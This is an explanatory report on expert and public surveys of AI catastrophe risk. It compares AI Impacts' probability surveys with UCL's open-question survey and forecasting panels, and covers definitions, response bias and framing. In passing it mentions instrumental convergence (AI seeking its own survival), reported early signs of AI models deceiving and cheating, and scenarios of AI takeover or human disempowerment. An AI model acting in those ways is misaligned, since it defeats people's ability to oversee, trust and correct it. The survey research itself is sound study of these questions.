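# How Severe Is the Risk from AI? Expert Surveys, Public Opinion and the Search for Consensus

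## What exactly is in dispute, and what would count as consensus?

Many AI researchers think there is some chance that artificial intelligence will one day cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. For more than a decade, survey researchers have asked the scientists who build AI, specialists in its dangers, forecasters with good track records and the general public how large that chance is. The answers cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control.

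Some of that spread is real disagreement about what AI will do, and some comes from comparing answers to different questions.

### Which outcome?

Extinction risk, the chance that every human dies, is the easiest to state, but forecasters need a rule for settling the question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000. That threshold is very hard to reach. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably live through a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss an island or two.

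Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control of their future for good. Researchers usually group it with extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023, which asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects billions of people to survive under machines they cannot overrule should include that outcome in their answer.

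The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive, which today would be over 800 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but both took decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

Other researchers use a much lower threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts, defines an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute has used a still lower threshold, asking about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

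An existential catastrophe is not always a global catastrophe as well. A takeover in which nobody dies is existential, but it does not count as a global catastrophe. A pandemic that kills a billion people is a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovers. Someone whose main worry is a quiet loss of control could therefore consistently think an existential catastrophe more likely than the death of 10% of humanity.

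One panel's answers show how much the choice of outcome matters. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that makes forecasts every month. The experts' median answers (the median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order) appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

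| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | – | 62% | – |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who both hold every belief in the table could still tell a reporter that the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 is 62% and 1% respectively, because they have different rows in mind.

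As the table also shows, estimates can change a lot with the deadline and the assumptions. Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the AI experts' median estimate for a global catastrophe as 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) to assume that AI able to replace human labour across the board would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, but the assumption may not explain the whole rise, because the follow-up question, unlike the original, did not define "extinction".

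Estimates that seem to contradict each other are often about different things. According to the abstract of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT experts put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. That is far higher than the tournament experts' 0.35% by 2030, but $100 billion in losses is enough to meet the MIT threshold, and a few bad cyberattacks might cause that much damage. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reported that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic saw a greater than 10% chance of AI eliminating all humans in the next decade, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's figure is higher, but it covers a vaguer outcome and has no deadline, so the two figures don't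 show which of them is more worried.

### Agreement about what?

"Experts agree" is ambiguous in a similar way, because people can agree on one aspect of AI risk while disagreeing on the rest.

People would agree on a probability if most of them gave similar numbers when asked about the same outcome and deadline. A median that stays the same between surveys is weak evidence of agreement, because the individual answers can still vary widely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the 2023 survey, found that the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016. But 38% of respondents gave at least 10% and about 42% gave less than 5%, so they did not agree on a probability.

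Agreement is easier to find on whether the risk deserves serious attention than on how large it is. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with a list of statements. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people generally claim and still be large enough to work on. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The 2022 tournament produced a similar pattern among people who had argued for months. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Yet when Hadshar and the institute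 looked at how the two groups would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among various threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

Agreement on what to do is narrower again. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. They were split on the pace of AI development. Grace and colleagues found that about 35% would feel most optimistic about humanity's future with slower progress over the next five years, 27% with the current speed and 38% with faster progress. Majority support for safety research therefore does not imply majority support for slowing down. People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the risk. For example, a person who fears extinction and a person who fears fraud might both support compulsory testing of new AI models.

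Finally, people can agree on the state of the evidence, meaning what researchers have observed, how good the studies are and which questions remain open. Assessment reports, which are long reviews by appointed panels, aim for this kind of agreement. More than 100 experts contributed to the second such report on AI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and had full discretion over its content. It makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026). Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that the evidence now included early signs of deception and cheating by AI models. Two readers who accept all of this evidence can still arrive at very different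 probabilities if one sees the deception as an early defect that engineers will fix and the other sees it as the start of a trend.

### Who the groups are

In most surveys, "machine-learning researchers" means people who have recently published at the field's leading conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. They know the technology well, but they are not experts in forecasting, and most have not spent long on this question. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

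AI safety specialists, who study how to keep advanced AI systems under control and working towards the goals people intend, know the arguments about catastrophe best. One basic concept in their field is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. In Field's sample, 63% of the experts had at most heard of it. But many safety specialists presumably chose the work because they already thought the risk was large, so it is hard to say whether their knowledge produced their concern or the other way round. Surveys also reach few of them. Field's sample contained around ten, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

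Superforecasters earned the name by predicting events over short time horizons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and mostly in geopolitics and economics. There is little evidence on whether this skill carries over to technical questions that will be resolved in 2100. Researchers often compare superforecasters with "experts", a word that covers different people in different studies. The tournament had a separate group of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an expert panel that includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. Two "expert medians" may therefore come from quite different populations.

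Insiders at the companies that build the most capable AI systems see models before the public does. For that reason, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, thought it reckless not to take them seriously, but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Critics suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them.

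The public is everyone else, and it does not always worry more than experts do. In the 2026 panel, the public's median estimate for the event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion was 35%, compared with 62% for experts.

### Some survey vocabulary

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person with a 5% credence in extinction from AI thinks it is about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of twenty. The number describes the person's belief, which may be badly wrong.

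The mean, or ordinary average, can differ greatly from the median when probabilities are low. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% but the mean is 20%, because the one very high answer pulls the average up. The 2023 survey had a similar gap. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among the 1,321 researchers who gave a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. A journalist could accurately report either figure, though the mean makes for a more alarming headline.

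In a random sample, researchers pick people by chance from the whole population of interest, so the sample should resemble the population apart from chance differences, whose likely size statisticians can calculate. In a self-selected sample, such as the signatories of a petition, people put themselves forward. Expert surveys tend to fall in between. For the 2023 survey, the researchers wrote to nearly everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before, about 18,500 working addresses, but replying was voluntary and 15% did.

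Non-response bias is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. Researchers with strong feelings about AI risk, for example, may be more likely to answer a survey about it. For the earlier 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared 399 researchers who had not replied with those who had, and found little difference in citation counts, seniority, gender or country of origin. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could not compare the two groups' opinions about AI because the non-respondents had not given any.

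A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording the same question differently. Researchers detect it by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the question, which is different from drawing a random sample. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The other half gave the chance that this would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the researchers found an even chance within 17 years from the first set of answers and within 34 years from the second.

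Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind without a prompt, which is different from how probable a person thinks the danger is. Someone may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% in a survey but never mention AI when a pollster asks what the country's biggest problems are. The word "concern" is also ambiguous, since people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two.

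### Four dates

- **2016.** The first large survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues heard from 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted. Smaller polls came earlier, among them one that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.
- **May 2023.** A one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The sentence contains no probability.
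- **Early 2025.** The first International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, had commissioned.
- **September 2026.** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in public that AI developers sincerely expect their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Two senior colleagues backed Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, while also judging the risk from present models to be low, as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) records.

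## What do AI researchers answer when they are surveyed?

The best-known results of two surveys, each of thousands of AI researchers, seem to conflict. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has repeatedly asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the median answer has always been at least 5%. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Each team has criticised the other's methods.

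### Asking for a probability

Katja Grace has led all four rounds of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in these six venues in 2022, found email addresses for 20,066 and received 2,778 replies.

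To limit non-response bias, the researchers described the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, because a trial had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate, and they sent at least four reminders. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short, and the wording of some questions varied at random.

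All participants answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist at some point, they divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Nearly everyone also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording, the median was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

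Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. The 70% of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority must therefore have included many of the optimists.

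The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while the median for an extremely good outcome halved, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. But the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and others, which asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes and got a median of only 2% for "extremely bad", so it would be a mistake to treat the steady 5% as a precise measurement.

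AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers varied widely, and the commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%.

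The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the shift behind it was fairly small. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher. About 47% did so across the three wordings used in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. That difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the mean on the general question rose only about two points, from 16.2%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a different mix of people may explain part of the change.

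The 2024 figures have two other limits. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. The answers are also two years old, and the field has moved very quickly since.

### Asking for one worry

The UCL team thought that asking researchers for predictions hides the uncertainty and variety of their views. They wanted to know whether the public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, matched what ordinary researchers think (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They identified 165,226 people who had written papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or language processing posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers,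 often before formal publication. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, with two reminders and no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the analysis covers 4,260 responses.

This population was broader than the one AI Impacts had surveyed, and included scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

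Many of the questions had fixed options, but the result that attracted attention came from an open one: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers. After an attempt with topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, one researcher read a tenth of the answers and sorted them into 65 categories. The team then discussed and refined the scheme, and sorted all the answers into 51 categories, with up to three for a single answer. Here are some of the results:

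| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No single concern dominated. Existential risk got a small share of the answers, but so did mainstream concerns such as inequality and privacy. With answers divided among 51 categories, most shares were bound to be small.

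The 3.4% also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, though AI Impacts' questions treat severe and permanent disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. The safety category includes a warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks) is coming and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The categories of existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. That is roughly an upper limit for these concerns, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of the answers express no fear of catastrophe.

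The coders may also have undercounted catastrophic worries. Karanam, who did most of the coding, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the respondents who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. An answer from someone thinking of an engineered pandemic would have looked much like one from someone thinking of phishing emails. Karanam also concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

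What people named depended partly on whether they expected AGI. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was named by 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

### How both results can be true

In the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI at 5% or more, but a respondent in that group could still be optimistic overall. For example, a researcher might give 15% to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 25% to a neutral one, 15% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. She would be among the 58% while giving good outcomes a 55% chance and bad ones 20%.

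The following June she gets the UCL questionnaire, which asks for the one thing that worries her most. She thinks criminals and propagandists are practically certain to use AI, since they already do, and she has just read about a deepfake in an election. She types "misuse by bad actors". The UCL coders file this under malicious use, so her answer is not counted under existential risk.

A researcher could give AI Impacts a 5% probability of disaster and name a concern other than existential risk to UCL without contradicting herself or changing her mind. AI Impacts measured how probable she thinks a disaster is, and UCL measured which concern is most salient to her. If every researcher answered as she did, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk. The UCL result therefore doesn't limit how many researchers could think a catastrophe is possible,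 and the AI Impacts result is weak evidence of what is on researchers' minds.

Her answers are still slightly odd. If she means extinction, a 5% chance of it amounts to 400 million expected deaths among today's 8 billion people, which is far more than she probably expects from fraud and propaganda. Someone who ranked worries by probability times harm would have named extinction. She may believe her 5% but, like most people, worry about what is near and familiar. Or she may have had no view on extinction until she had to put a number on a questionnaire, and chosen 5% as a polite way to say it was unlikely but possible. The critics of AI Impacts would favour the second explanation, but the two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show which is right.

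There is good evidence, though, that a single open question misses many concerns researchers hold. In the UCL survey itself, only 1.1% of answers named training data as the main worry. Yet when O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly about the text and images used to train AI, more than 65% of researchers wanted limits on what companies may use, through either explicit permission or a right to opt out.

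The AI Impacts survey, which produced the 5% median, also found that researchers were more concerned about misuse than about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. In 2023 the team asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly ranked seventh by extreme concern.

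In a small poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports. But 37.9% picked malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% picked structural effects such as the concentration of power. Both ranked ahead of alignment problems. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about ten points, and the two questions cover different periods.

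The two large surveys together give a rough idea of how common her position is. At least 38% of AI Impacts' respondents gave a 10% or higher chance to an extremely bad outcome, while at most about 12% of the answers in UCL's survey were about losing control to AI or dying because of it. If both samples represented the same researchers, at least a quarter of them would put the risk at 10% or more and still name something else as their main worry. The true share could well be different, because the samples differ and some of those who named misuse may have had a mass-casualty attack in mind, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

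### Who replied, and who did not

In both surveys, most of the people who received an invitation ignored it. The teams also disagree about how to count the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, whereas AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the series, puts the UCL rate at 4%. Both figures are correct. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4% counts only the responses in the analysis. The same choice affects AI Impacts' own rate:

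| What counts as a reply | AI Impacts, 2023 (18,459 working addresses) | UCL, 2024 (99,516 invitations) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Entered the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts had a higher response rate than UCL on every measure, by a factor of two to three and a half. Part of the gap may be an artefact of the calculation, because AI Impacts excluded the 8% of its emails that bounced and UCL reports no such correction. The $50 that AI Impacts offered respondents presumably also raised its rate. UCL excluded completed questionnaires from its analysis if the respondent had not ticked the consent box.

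The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. In the online discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post that summarised the results, a commenter who conducts surveys pointed out that leading medical journals usually ask for at least 60%, and suspected that researchers with no fear of AI had ignored the email. AI Impacts replies that response rates fall as mailing lists grow, and cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which those sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. This shows that the rate is normal, but not that the people who replied are typical, which was the commenter's point.

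A better way to judge the problem is to ask how large the bias would have to be to change the result much, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did in the same discussion. He started from the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausible for an invitation that didn't mention risk. The largest differences the team had found between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold. A bias of that size would put the true share at 30% or 50%, depending on its direction.

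The median of 5% is sensitive to who replied. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers who held that view were even 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, they would be a minority of the field, and the true median would be below 5%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the finding that a large share of researchers sees a real risk is fairly safe.

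Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gave other researchers' reasons to doubt the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer her invitation. She suspected that the people who do answer tend to have fewer emails to deal with or a stronger wish to be heard, and so tend to be junior. She was right that senior researchers reply less often. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, as did 56% of those with over 10,000. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty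 years in their field.

Other groups were underrepresented too. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, the same as academics'. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%. If people in Asia had replied at the average rate, the results would therefore have shown slightly more worry.

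Mitchell also objected that the team had left out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES, where many specialists in present-day harms publish. AI Impacts has no data on how those researchers would have answered. When the team expanded the survey from two venues to six, researchers from the added venues held opinions close to those of the original group. But all six are mainstream technical venues, so this is only limited evidence that ethics researchers would have answered similarly.

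Few people left the questionnaire once they had started answering, which limits the bias that would arise if unworried people disliked the questions and quit. According to AI Impacts, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In the organisation's worst case, the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of the rest. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

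That calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the questionnaire and answered nothing, about 15% of those who opened it. AI Impacts thinks few of them left because of the extinction questions, since people could see only three pages without answering and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would drop only from 58% to about 49%.

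Grace's strongest evidence that activists did not drive the results comes from respondents who had thought little about the topic. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to complete a survey to raise the alarm about it. But the same evidence suggests that many of the answers are first reactions. Christiano also concluded this, and considered it a much larger complication than the response rate.

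The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) accepts that some self-selection is likely and warns readers not to make too much of the results, but it doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents. AI Impacts also complained that the team's method of choosing its population was opaque. The 2026 paper answers this complaint by setting out the subject categories, the dates and the random selection.

### Whether the questions were fair

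Some critics object to the questions in the AI Impacts survey, regardless of how many researchers replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One of his objections was that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts.

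The question with the five outcomes requires respondents to assume that machines will reach that level, but the three direct questions about extinction and disempowerment do not. In those, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances, or a failure to control AI, will cause such an outcome, and anyone who thinks machines will never reach that level can answer 0%. Yet the direct questions drew slightly higher estimates than the five-outcome question, so the assumption can't be what made the answers alarming.

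Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. That is largely true, though one of the three direct questions named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and respondents' estimates were no lower for it. Dietterich's broader complaint, that few respondents would have analysed the risk carefully before answering, is stronger, and AI Impacts doesn't really dispute it. It calls the forecasts rough estimates but says they still matter because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the answers show otherwise.

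O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' whole approach. They say it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" in the field. The criticism about diversity is unconvincing. The 2023 answers ranged from near zero to near certainty, and AI Impacts reports the distribution as well as the median. The point about framing is fairer, because a questionnaire that mentions extinction will get answers about it, including from people who would never have raised it themselves, and an open question avoids that.

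But UCL's question is limited too, since it leaves room for only one worry, and that makes it a poor basis for some of the team's claims. According to the paper's abstract, only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, and according to the full title of Karanam's article, the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. The researcher in the example would have said she was concerned if anyone had asked her about a 5% chance of extinction. The survey shows only that few researchers put existential risk first.

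Both teams also came to the subject with a point of view. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one donor, and that it spent much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. The UCL researchers specialise in the social study of science. Their first report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists a British government-funded programme on responsible AI among the funders. They argue that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones. Neither team's background shows that anyone distorted the results, but these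 backgrounds may help explain why one team asked about extinction and the other about everyday worries.

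## How much does the answer depend on who is asked?

AI Impacts and the UCL team both surveyed people who publish AI papers, but there are other ways to define an expert. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on preventing human extinction asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, far above the 5% or 10% that AI Impacts has got from researchers. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median probability of 2% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

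The groups were asked different questions, which explains part of the gap. They also differ in what their members know and in how people become members.

### A panel of people whom governments might consult

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits the experts on its monthly panel from four groups. It looks for computer scientists among the most-cited AI researchers and those who wrote top-rated conference papers, and for economists mainly among those who write about AI and technology. Industry members come from the teams behind leading models and from heavily funded AI companies, and policy members come from research organisations prominent in the debate. The institute also invited everyone on Time magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI, and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey.

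The institute had drawn up its own list of people to invite, so it could compare respondents with invitees. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the two groups had similar experience and citation counts. But 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. The institute defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI labs made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of invitees.

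Christiano had thought it implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey. The panel's figures make a bias of that size seem less implausible. However, ties to effective altruism are only a rough proxy for worry, and joining a monthly panel takes more commitment than filling in one questionnaire.

The institute corrects for these differences by "raking", a standard method in opinion polling. It gives less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones until the mix of respondents resembles the original list. In the first survey, raking cut the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the share of lab staff to 16%, and the results barely changed. But the early surveys covered AI progress, science and adoption, and ties to effective altruism might matter more on a question about mass death. Raking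 also counts each lab employee on the panel about twice, which helps only if they think like their colleagues who didn't take part.

### What the conditional forecasts add

The panel made its catastrophe forecasts in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It considered a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

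The resulting estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning the probabilities people would give if they already knew which scenario had come true. To reach a single overall probability, a person has to weigh each conditional forecast by how likely they think the scenario is. With only two scenarios, the sum would be:

overall risk = (chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid) + (chance of slow progress × risk if slow)

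Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the panel's median risks by 2100, which are 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. Ana thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, so her overall risk is 4%. Ben thinks it has a 75% chance, so his is 8%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Cleo, like Ana, gives rapid progress a 25% chance, but she thinks the risk in that case is 26%. Her overall risk is 8%, like Ben's, but new evidence about the pace of AI would affect their estimates very differently.

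Even in the rapid scenario, the experts place half of the century's AI risk after 2050, with a median forecast of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. They think the pace of progress mainly affects the risk from AI itself. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, but only about 30% in the slow one. By rough arithmetic on the medians, the risk from everything else is about 5% in both.

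However, experts disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so closely connected with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same nuclear war but disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

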